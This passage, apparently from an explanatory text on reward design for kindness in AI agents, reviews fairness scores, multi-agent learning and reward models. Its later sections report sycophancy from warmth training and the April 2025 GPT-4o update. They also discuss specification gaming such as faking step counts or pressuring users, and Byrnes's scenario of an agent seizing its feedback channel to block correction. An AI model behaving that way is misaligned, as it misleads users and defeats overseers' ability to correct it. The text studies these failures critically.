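| Help (0, 3), drive on (1, 0) or crush the shopping (0, −3) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Help at no loss (1, 3) or drive on (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |

In the third row, the robot gives the same help as before, but its score halves because it could have done something far worse. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *Some Thoughts on Rabin Fairness*, say this dependence on the worst option needs discussion. They also note that the score can't rise above 0 when only one option is efficient, as in the fourth row. This applies to the man who was too ill to use his theatre ticket. Ringing the box office loses him nothing, so he would score 0 for calling and −1 for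 not calling. Rabin's function is therefore stricter than the ordinary idea of kindness, because it treats a favour that loses the giver nothing as a minimum requirement.

The function also depends on beliefs, because Rabin calculates the payoffs from what the agent expects the other person to do. If the robot holds out a bag to someone who unexpectedly walks off, the attempt still scores 0.5. Designers could extend this to the robot's expectations about its own grip, so that a careful attempt to save the eggs would count even if they broke. A robot that chose to drive on but sent a tin back by accident would score −0.5 for that choice. But the reward function would then need access to the robot's expectations, which a camera can't record.

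Rabin's own model doesn't reward kindness to strangers. He gives each person the utility

$$U_i = \pi_i + \tilde f_j\,(1 + f_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the person's own payoff, $f_i$ is their kindness to the other, and $\tilde f_j$ is how kind they believe the other is being to them. Somebody who has dropped their shopping has done the robot neither good nor harm, so $\tilde f_j = 0$, the utility reduces to the task reward, and the robot drives on. Towards someone it believed to be unkind, it would gain by being unkind in return. A designer who wants strangers to get help has to leave out the reciprocity and reward the score directly, with $R = r_{\text{own}} + \lambda f$. Helping then returns $0.5\lambda + 9$ and driving on $10 - 0.5\lambda$, so the robot helps if $\lambda$ is above 1.

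Because the function divides by the range, help worth 300 would score 0.5, the same as help worth 3. This stops people from getting more attention by exaggerating their needs, but it also gives the robot the same incentive to pick up a pencil as to call an ambulance. A designer would probably want to keep a welfare term alongside the score.

The score discourages the robot from causing spills to clean them up. If knocking a bag down takes no time, the robot's options are to knock it down (1, −3) or leave it alone (1, 0). Knocking it down scores −1, and picking up the shopping afterwards adds only 0.5.

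### Estimating intention from impact

Rabin's function needs a list of the agent's options and the payoff of each to the other person. In a complicated environment, nobody can write that list out. Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023), in *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have agents learn to make a similar comparison for themselves. In their method, KindMARL, each agent judges the intentions of every fellow agent as follows:

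1. It trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and everybody's actions.
2. After each step, it measures how far the state predicted from the actual actions differs from the previous state.
3. It repeats the prediction with the fellow's action replaced by each of that fellow's alternatives, and notes the largest difference.
4. It divides the difference from step 2 by the largest one from step 3. The result, $d_j$, is its estimate of fellow $j$'s intention.

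The agent then adds a social term to its own reward. With $N$ agents, and with $w_k$ and $w_j$ for the recent rewards of agent $k$ and fellow $j$ (a running total in which older rewards fade), the term is

$$-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne k} d_j \max(w_j - w_k, 0) \;-\; \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne k} d_j \max(w_k - w_j, 0)$$

The first sum penalises agent $k$ for having less than other agents, like envy, and the second penalises it for having more, like guilt. Without $d_j$, this is an earlier method called inequity aversion. KindMARL increases the guilt penalty when the other agent's action had a large effect, on the theory that the other agent helped create the state that agent $k$ profits from.

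$d_j$ has no sign, so it measures how much an action changed the scene but not whether the change was for better or worse. A robot that tips a bag over may score as high as one that picks it up, while an agent that deliberately leaves the last apples on a tree so that more can grow may score close to zero. "Relative impact" would be a better name for $d_j$. The reward also goes to the wrong agent for the robot's purposes, because a fellow's kind act changes the observer's reward but not the fellow's.

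Alamiyan-Harandi and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and an agent can't clean and harvest at once. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. Each number is the total reward of all agents late in training, averaged over seven runs of Cleanup or five of Harvest. Social influence, one of the comparison methods, rewards agents for affecting what others do next.

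| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 470.9 | 622.2 |
| Inequity aversion | 401.6 | 494.7 |
| Social influence | 525.3 | 475.5 |
| KindMARL | 757.4 | 678.5 |

KindMARL did best in both environments, although it beat selfish learning in Harvest by only 9%. It is not clear which aversion, if any, the agents were trained with. Alamiyan-Harandi and colleagues describe them as averse to being ahead, but report $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0$, which in their formula penalises being behind.

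A third test used traffic data from Hangzhou, with an agent controlling the lights at each of 16 intersections. With a standard guilt weight of 0.05, KindMARL cut the average journey to 316.9 seconds, compared with 336.7 for inequity aversion and 347.4 for an existing traffic method. When the experimenters searched for the best weights for each method, in shorter training runs, plain inequity aversion did better, averaging 309.1 seconds to KindMARL's 319.9. KindMARL's best setting had $\beta = -1$, which turns the penalty for being ahead into a bonus, so guilt can't have been what shortened those journeys. The tests give some evidence that weighting by impact helps agents to coordinate, but none measured whether agents treated each other more kindly.

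### Responsibility for someone else's loss

Guilt in the everyday sense depends on who made the choice, so people feel worse about a friend's loss if they caused it than if the friend did. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) built this difference into a reward and tried to set its size from human data.

Mehta and Shah used records of 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery with two equally likely results. Sometimes a participant chose for themselves alone, sometimes for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few rounds, the participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much a participant's happiness fell after the partner got a bad result, both when the participant had made the choice and when the partner had. They used the difference between the two falls, 1.118, as the guilt weight $w$.

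Two artificial agents then took turns choosing for both in a similar lottery. After a risky choice, the agent that made it had its payoff reduced by

$$w \max(0,\, \text{EV} - r_p)$$

where EV is the lottery's average payoff and $r_p$ is what the partner received. Suppose the lottery pays 25 or −5, so that EV is 10. If the partner gets −5, the shortfall is 15 and the chooser loses about 16.8. If the partner gets 25, the chooser loses nothing, even though it took the same gamble with somebody else's money. Each penalty therefore depends on luck, but over many rounds the average penalty is about 8.4, which discourages the gamble itself. An agent that didn't make the choice pays no penalty.

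Without guilt, the agents chose the safe option in 10% of rounds. They chose it in 15% with $w = 0.5$, 40% with $w = 1$, and 46% with $w = 1.118$. The human participants chose it in 48% of rounds when a partner was involved.

The match is weaker than it looks, because the estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so the data are compatible with no guilt or with several times as much. The weight is in happiness points per bad result, but the reward applies it to lottery payoffs, so the units don't match. Mehta and Shah trained each setting only once, and since the safe rate rose steeply with $w$, other values a little above 1 would probably have matched about as well. They treat the number as a starting assumption rather than a confirmed effect. They also call the agents neurally calibrated, although the number comes from happiness ratings, not brain scans. The form of the penalty is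 more convincing than its size, because it applies only to losses that followed from the agent's own choice.

### Judging how others fare without seeing their rewards

Guilt, inequity aversion and Rabin's function all require the agent to know what the other person got. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents that could see what the others observed and did, but not what rewards they received. Each agent learned from experience to predict its own reward, then used the same predictor to estimate what it would have earned in the others' place. This assumes that the others are rewarded for similar things, and Empathic DQN relies on a similar assumption.

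Mohamed and colleagues used the estimates in two ways. The first adds a social term to the agent's reward, such as a penalty for being ahead of others. The second leaves the reward unchanged but reinforces an action more strongly if the others' situation then turns out better than the agent's own value function predicted. Rabin's function also compares the result with a reference point, but its reference is a fair share rather than what the agent expected.

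The clearest test was a game called Escape Room. At each step, an agent can stay put, pull a lever at a loss of 1, or wait at a door. If at least half of the agents pull the lever together, everyone at the door earns 10. With five agents, the best total is 17, from three at the lever and two at the door. Agents trained only on their own reward never learned to pull the lever. Agents with the estimates reached the best total when they either used a benevolent term in the policy update, or added an inequality penalty to the reward and forecast what each agent would earn next.

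In a version of Cleanup with five agents, benevolent agents that saw the others' true rewards collected the most apples, about 1,530, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. Inequality-averse agents with estimates and forecasts collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples. Mohamed and colleagues think the true rewards were misleading here because they make an agent that has just eaten look far ahead of one that is cleaning. The forecasts correct for this, since the cleaner is about to have apples too.

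These results are averages over eight training runs, and the method had clear failures. When agents could see only part of the map, the forecasts of other agents' positions were inaccurate, and cooperation among the inequality-averse agents collapsed, though the benevolent policy update kept working. In another test, two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents using estimated rewards still cooperated, but neither they nor agents that saw the true rewards accounted for this difference when sharing.

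Escape Room also had a problem that doesn't show in the totals. Whenever a group learned to escape, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues tried a ledger that recorded each agent's estimated returns across episodes and gave less value to further gains for agents that had been ahead. The agents then shared the work of pulling the lever, but their total fell to about a quarter of the best possible because they had no signal showing whose turn it was.

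### Why a reward without memory can't express taking turns

Turn-taking is hard for a more basic reason, which is that its reward depends on earlier turns, however good the estimates are. A reward is called Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Rabin's function can be a Markov reward because all the options it compares are open to the agent at the same moment. A reward based on the ledger in Escape Room is Markov only if the state includes the ledger.

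Suppose the robot can help one of two neighbours, A or B, in the morning and one in the afternoon. It should help each of them once, in either order. The state is the time of day. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the rewards for helping A or B in the morning, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the rewards for helping them in the afternoon, with any discount already applied.

| Plan | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
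| A, then B | Yes | $m_A + n_B$ |
| B, then A | Yes | $m_B + n_A$ |
| A twice | No | $m_A + n_A$ |
| B twice | No | $m_B + n_B$ |

The two acceptable plans together earn $m_A + m_B + n_A + n_B$, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable plans earn the maximum, $M$, each pair's total is $2M$. Since neither unacceptable plan can earn more than $M$, each must earn $M$. Any reward that makes both acceptable plans optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Letting the acceptable plans earn different amounts doesn't help. If each earned more than either unacceptable plan, the acceptable pair would have a larger total, but the two totals are always equal.

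*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with this structure to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. It also gives an efficient algorithm that, for a small environment, either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. When Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on randomly generated tasks, nearly every setting they tried had some tasks that no Markov reward could express. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another, though they caution that such trends may depend on their choice of environments.

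A designer can avoid the problem by choosing one acceptable plan. If $m_A$ and $n_B$ are 1 and the other rewards are 0, the robot will always help A and then B, which is fair. This fails when chance decides who needs help. Suppose one neighbour, picked at random, drops their shopping in the morning, and both drop theirs in the afternoon. The right choice in the afternoon depends on whom the robot helped in the morning. A robot that knows only the time of day will help the same person twice on half of all days, whatever rule it follows.

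### What memory costs

The remedy is to record in the state who has already had help. The afternoon becomes two states, "A has had help" and "B has had help", and the robot earns 1 for helping the other person and 0 for helping the same one again. Before discounting, both acceptable plans now earn 1 and both unacceptable plans earn 0. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness over time often depends on history, and that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle this if the state includes enough memory.

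The designer still has to decide when to check the record. Alamdari and colleagues describe two ways to send 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to the first country for two months and then the same to the second. The other sends each country 10,000 a month. If the reward for fairness is calculated at the end, both plans earn the same amount, although under the first plan the second country waits two months for any vaccine.

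For two neighbours and one day, the robot's memory only has to distinguish two cases, but it grows quickly if the robot has to track how much help each of many people has received. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) calculate this growth for a memory that stores each person's total benefit. If a person can gain up to 3 per step and the memory records totals in units of 3, it needs about 100 possible values per person after 100 steps. With ten people, that makes $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, combinations, and the number keeps rising as long as the robot is in service. A neural network doesn't store each combination separately, but it has to handle totals larger than any it has processed before. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, agents with perfect memory failed to learn fair policies as the time horizon grew.

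Kumar and Yeoh's solution is to discount past benefits. At each step, the robot multiplies the old total by a factor $\gamma_p$ below 1 before adding the new benefit, so the total can never exceed $3/(1-\gamma_p)$. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$ the limit is 30, or about ten values per person, and ten people need about $10^{10}$ combinations however long the robot runs. This number is still very large because discounting stops it from growing over time but not with the number of people. Kumar and Yeoh also think discounting can make the robot fairer. If Bob arrives after Alice has been the only person present for ten rounds, a robot with perfect memory may direct help to Bob until he has caught up, which penalises Alice for receiving help when nobody else needed it.

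The memory can also fade too quickly. With $\gamma_p = 0.9$, a favour counts for less than a tenth of its original value after 22 steps. A robot that updates its memory at every step of a delivery would lose its record of whom it had helped long before it met the same neighbours the following week. With $\gamma_p = 0.999$, the favour would take about 2,300 steps to fade that far, but the limit on each person's total would rise from 30 to 3,000.

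## Learning what counts as kind from human and simulated feedback

A programmer can look up how well another agent is doing in a simulated kitchen or a grid world, but not how much better a frightened person feels after talking to a language model. Developers therefore base the reward on judgements by people, or by programs that stand in for people, and these judges can favour a reply that doesn't help the user.

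### Turning comparisons into a score

One rater's 7 out of 10 is another rater's 5, so developers usually show people two replies to the same message and ask which is better. The reward model has to turn these choices into a score for a single reply. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from the 1950s that ranks competitors by the results of paired contests:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

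Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores the reward model gives them. For each comparison, training adjusts the reward model to reduce $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. This quantity is large when the model scores the rejected reply higher and close to zero when it scores the chosen reply much higher, so the model learns mostly from the comparisons it gets wrong.

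If 75 of 100 raters prefer the warmer of Lambert's two replies to the person panicking about a presentation, the best-fitting scores for the replies differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If 99 prefer it, the scores differ by about 4.6, and if the raters split evenly, the scores are equal.

Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, so the scores have no zero point that separates kind replies from unkind ones. If both replies insult the person, raters will still prefer the milder insult, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. The formula also treats disagreement between people as chance. The 25 raters who preferred the brisk reply may find the warm one patronising every time, but the scores reflect only that the warm reply wins three comparisons out of four. A language model trained on these scores will tend to be warm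 with everybody.

Raters compare ordinary replies, so the reward model's scores for very unusual ones are little better than guesses. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the language model's replies drift from those it wrote before reinforcement learning.

### Written principles in place of raters

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and it is hard to tell from thousands of clicks what the raters were looking for. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a language model does much of the judging according to a written list of principles. In the first stage, the model answers a message, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers, and a judging model estimates the probability that each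 fits a given principle better. These probabilities replace the raters' choices when developers train the reward model. In Anthropic's original experiments, people still compared answers for helpfulness, and the judging model assessed only harmlessness.

One principle for kindness might be to prefer the reply that leaves the person better able to cope, without agreeing to anything false. Anyone can read this principle, object to it and propose a better one, but it doesn't specify what would help a particular person cope. The judging model has to decide that case by case, based on what it learned in its own training. If it mistakes reassurance for help, it will probably repeat the mistake in thousands of comparisons, whereas if one human rater made that mistake, another might disagree.

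### RLVER: a simulated user's mood as the reward

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, replaced the rater with a simulated user who takes part in the conversation. A large language model plays the user, following a method called SAGE that researchers had designed for testing models. Each training conversation works as follows:

1. The simulated user receives a persona, a detailed account of some trouble in its life, an explicit goal for the conversation, and a hidden intention.
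2. The model in training replies to the user's opening message.
3. The simulated user reasons about how the reply made it feel and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100.
4. It writes its next message in a way that fits the new score, and the model replies again.
5. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to zero, or after a maximum number of turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

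Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available 7-billion-parameter model with no special training in emotional support. They wrote 500 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing, on problems such as academic stress and quarrels with friends. They compared two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They also compared having the model write out its thoughts about the user before each reply with having it reply directly.

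The main test, the Sentient Benchmark, uses the same kind of emotional conversation as the training. A second test covers everyday chat, with users who want to talk about an interest or who wait for the other side to keep the conversation going. The numbers are average final emotion scores.

| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| PPO, direct replies | 61.7 | 53.4 |
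| PPO, thoughts first | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, direct replies | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO, thoughts first | 72.0 | 53.0 |

The best model came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model of the time, which scored 82.4. The share of conversations ending with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's other abilities changed little. Its score went from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test, from 26.7 to 28.0 on a programming test, and from 70.4 to 68.6 on a test of following instructions.

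The comparison with Gemini favours the trained model, because DeepSeek-V3 plays the user by default in both training and evaluation. The test scenarios were new, but the trained model, unlike Gemini, had already had thousands of conversations to learn which replies this simulated user scores highly. The gain was also much smaller on everyday chat, where training closed only 39% of the gap between the original score and 100, compared with 76% on the Sentient Benchmark. After training, 30% of everyday conversations still ended with a score below 10.

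Wang and colleagues call the emotion score "verifiable", by analogy with rewards for mathematics, because the simulated user works out each change in the score through set reasoning steps. The analogy is loose, since the score is one language model's rating of another's reply and can't be checked against a known correct answer, as a sum can. Wang and colleagues report that the score correlates strongly with established psychological instruments, which is evidence that it measures something real. But a correlation among models that never trained on the score may weaken once a model has learned to raise it.

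The model learned more than a few soothing phrases. In the best run, replies that acknowledged a feeling the user had not put into words became more than eight times as frequent. Advice stayed rare. It lowered the user's score by about 4 points at first but later raised it, so the model seems to have learned when advice is welcome. Models that replied without writing out their thoughts tended to settle on stock reassurances such as "I'm here for you". Wang and colleagues also checked reply length and found that it did not explain the gains in score.

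The users' hidden intentions determine which replies the reward encourages. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the other side to agree. In another 57, the user wants sincere praise for what they did. A reply that gently suggests the user was partly at fault would probably lower the score in the first group, even if it were true and the user needed to hear it. In a further 132, the user wants help to reflect on themselves or a critical analysis of what went wrong. The training therefore does reward candour, but mainly for users who want it, whereas a good friend sometimes offers it to people who don't.

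### Rewarding happy faces

In 2001, before modern language models, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested building powerful machines whose basic motive would be love for all humans. Engineers would first train a simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the finished recogniser into more intelligent machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

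Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. A recogniser trained on photographs of smiling people learns one of many rules that separate them equally well from photographs of frowning people. A machine powerful enough to create any arrangement of matter would look for whatever best fits the learned rule, which might not be a person.

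Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, and that tiny smiley faces wouldn't fool it. His answer doesn't address more realistic failures. Even a perfect recogniser of smiles would reward a machine for drugging people, or for telling them that they had passed an exam they had failed. Their faces and voices really would be happy, but the mistake is to treat happiness as the whole of a person's good. RLVER has the same weakness on a small scale, although its reward comes from simulated feelings and the model can only send text.

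### How much of a high rating is real

A rating can mislead even if no one is trying to exploit it. Suppose a language model writes 16 replies to a message, and training favours the one with the highest rating. Each rating $R$ is the reply's true kindness $K$ plus an error $E$, and the two are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A reply can get a high rating because it is kind, because the error happens to be large, or both. Since the variances are equal, kindness and error on average contribute equally:

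$$\mathbb{E}[K \mid R] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(K)}{\operatorname{Var}(K) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}\, R = \frac{R}{2}$$

The best-rated of 16 replies has an average rating of 2.50 but an average kindness of 1.25, so half of the apparent gain is real. A judge who made no errors would have picked a reply with an average kindness of 1.77.

Under these assumptions, choosing from more replies still gives kinder ones, though the ratings overstate how kind they are. With 1,000 replies, the selected reply's rating rises to 4.58 and its kindness to 2.29.

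The result changes if a few replies have very large rating errors. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains something that raises its rating by 10 without making it any kinder, such as praise that raters can't resist. The chance of finding at least one such reply is 1.6% among 16 replies and 63% among 1,000, and it beats almost any reply without such an error. Going from 16 replies to 1,000 therefore raises the average rating of the highest-rated reply from 2.6 to 8.3, but lowers its average kindness from 1.23 to 0.97. Researchers call this over-optimisation, which means pushing a measure so hard that the thing it was supposed to measure gets worse.

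Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to writing 1,000 replies to each message and keeping the one with the highest rating, because over a long training run it tries many replies and reinforces those with high ratings. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits this effect, but it also limits how much kinder the model can become. The developer sees only the ratings, which keep improving, and so can't tell when to stop.

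### Warmer models make more mistakes

Kindness in conversation shows partly in manner. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer manner does harm. They used five models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT at the time. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies. This supervised training used no reward, so over-optimisation of a rating cannot explain the results.

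Ibrahim and colleagues asked the models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for general knowledge. When the user also said they felt sad, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. It narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

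The models also became more sycophantic, agreeing more often with users who were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues added a false belief to some questions, such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's London." On these questions, warmth training raised the error rate by 11 percentage points, or by 12.1 if the message also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

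Fine-tuning by itself did not cause the extra errors. Three of the models were separately trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, neutral style, and their error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm models wrote shorter replies, but after adjusting for length, their error rates were still 6.99 points higher on average than the originals'. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who ran only these tests could easily have missed the problem.

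It is less clear how often this would matter in practice. The tests used questions with definite answers, and people may rarely state a false belief about geography while sharing something sad. Commercial developers also use more elaborate training. But Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models are too affirming when they give personal advice, which is when people are most likely to want kindness.

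Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to link warmth with agreement from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to avoid hurting someone. They measure warmth by how much a reply leads people to infer good intentions. A model can score higher on this measure by changing its tone, and in these experiments that change also made the model less useful to its users.

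### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind in a commercial product happened when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had noticed by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

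OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the company's written principles (the Model Spec), and is liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also suspects that other parts of the update, such as the model's memory of earlier conversations, contributed to the sycophancy.

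An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal could have this effect. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour the flattering one by 2 points. If the ratings have a weight of 0.3, the candid reply scores 0.4 higher overall. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher, even though nobody has changed the main signal or decided that flattery is good. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy throughout, but a written principle has little influence on training if other rewards outweigh it.

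OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, and its tests before the launch missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence, since a model trained to win approval will tend to get it whether or not it has improved. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

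### Letting feedback adjust the reward

If a fixed measure goes wrong when an agent pursues it too hard, a designer could keep changing the measure, as Silver and Sutton (2025) propose in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that future agents should learn mainly from the effects of their own actions. They criticise rewards that depend on "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges an action without waiting to see what it does. They prefer what they call grounded rewards, which measure consequences, such as a person's report of how a cake tasted rather than an expert's rating of the recipe.

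A reward of this kind might combine many measurements. If a user asks to become fitter, the reward could depend on their heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The user also says from time to time how satisfied they are, and this feedback changes how the reward combines the measurements. One way to write the scheme is

$$R_w = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w^* = \arg\max_w F(\pi_w)$$

where the $x_i$ are the measurements, the $w_i$ are their weights, $\pi_w$ is the policy that the agent learns from the reward $R_w$, and $F$ is the user's satisfaction with that policy. The agent learns from a large number of cheap measurements, and the weights need only occasional feedback from the user. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation.

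For the delivery robot, the measurements could include parcels delivered, items returned to their owners, and time spent blocking the pavement. If people complained that the robot kept grabbing their bags to be helpful, the weight on returned items would fall. Silver and Sutton expect that such a system could often correct a bad reward gradually. In the thought experiment of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, they suggest that signs of human concern would change the machine's reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

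Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the scheme would fail with very capable agents. An agent rewarded for a user's recorded steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. One rewarded for signs of happiness or for positive feedback could pressure people into giving them, or alter the people. These are all forms of specification gaming. Byrnes argues that even if the scheme had a hundred measurements to choose from, a clever method of choosing a combination wouldn't help if every possible combination would lead a capable agent to do something dangerous.

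Byrnes also argues that corrections can arrive too late. A planning agent uses its value function to decide which plan looks good, and the reward corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out the plan. This delay is harmless if the agent bakes a bad cake, but if its plan was to take control of the feedback channel, the correction may never come. He accepts that developers can currently switch an agent off, change the reward and try again, but he expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the change and act to prevent it.

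Silver and Sutton therefore disagree with Byrnes mainly about whether people will still be able to correct the agent when its reward turns out to be wrong. Silver and Sutton assume they will, while Byrnes assumes a sufficiently capable agent will obstruct them. To support his claim that every combination is dangerous, he gives examples rather than a proof, and the examples involve agents far more powerful than the systems of 2025. He partly exempts the language models of that time, whose kind behaviour he thinks comes largely from imitating human writing. He thinks a reward function that produces compassionate agents probably exists, but that nobody yet knows what it is.

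The GPT-4o case gives some support to both sides. OpenAI noticed the fault within days and reversed it, much as Silver and Sutton would hope. But the reward went wrong partly because OpenAI had added user feedback to it, and Silver and Sutton's scheme relies on user feedback to correct the reward. If people's satisfaction rises when a model flatters them, the scheme will shift the weights towards flattery, even if the agent does not plan it.

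### Remedies and their measured effects

One obvious remedy is to make the judge harder to please. Wang and colleagues tried this with a stricter simulated user, which responded positively only when the model addressed its actual goal and was not allowed to reveal its hidden intention. Their standard user could also be won over by general encouragement. When they tested both users on the same set of replies, the standard one reacted positively to 52.4% and the stricter one to 33.1%. They then trained models with each user, using PPO:

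| Training | Score with standard users | Score with stricter users |
|---|---|---|
| Standard user, thoughts first | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Stricter user, thoughts first | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard user, direct replies | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Stricter user, direct replies | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the stricter user gave worse results, even when the model was also tested with that user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely pleases such a user, so it gets too little positive feedback to learn what works. Starting with the easier user and switching to the stricter one later might help, but they did not report trying this. In the table, the best model's score also falls by almost 20 points when its users stop responding to general encouragement, which suggests that part of its original score came from users being easy to please.

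Having the model write out its reasoning before it replied raised the benchmark score by 17.5 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO. This helps prevent stock reassurances, but it doesn't address sycophancy, because a model can use the reasoning to work out what the user wants to hear.

Few ways of keeping a warm model accurate have been tested. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking an unmodified model to be warm in its standing instructions generally harmed accuracy less than fine-tuning it. The effect was also less consistent, and performance still fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another when users expressed false beliefs. Training models to be cold mostly preserved or improved accuracy, but removed the warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.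 They tested neither idea and say that whether a model can keep both qualities this way remains an open question.

OpenAI responded mostly by promising changes to its procedures. It said it would add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations, allow behaviour problems to block a release even when user tests look good, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version early. These measures could stop a sycophantic model from reaching the public, but OpenAI gave no figures for how well they work, and they don't make the reward more accurate. OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

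Designers can also collect more judgements of each reply. In the earlier calculation, averaging four raters with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, so the real share of the apparent gain rises from a half to four fifths. The best-rated of 16 replies then has an average kindness of 1.58 instead of 1.25. But raters often make the same mistakes. If half of the error variance comes from a weakness that every rater shares, such as a liking for flattery, the real share can't rise above two thirds, however many raters there are. The same limit applies to asking one simulated user repeatedly.

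Adding judges who make different mistakes would therefore be more useful. A fact-checker is not swayed by compliments, and an expert tester may notice a change in tone that users enjoy. The person who received the advice can also judge it again after seeing its consequences, though this feedback comes late.

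## Setting the weight of kindness against the task

The delivery robot stops for dropped shopping only if $3\lambda$ exceeds 1, the reward it gives up by helping. More generally, if helping takes $c$ from the task and gives the other person $b$, the robot helps when

$$\lambda b > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda > \frac{c}{b}$$

If the benefit arrives late, discounting shrinks it and raises the threshold. The threshold varies by situation, but the designer usually has to pick one $\lambda$ for all situations.

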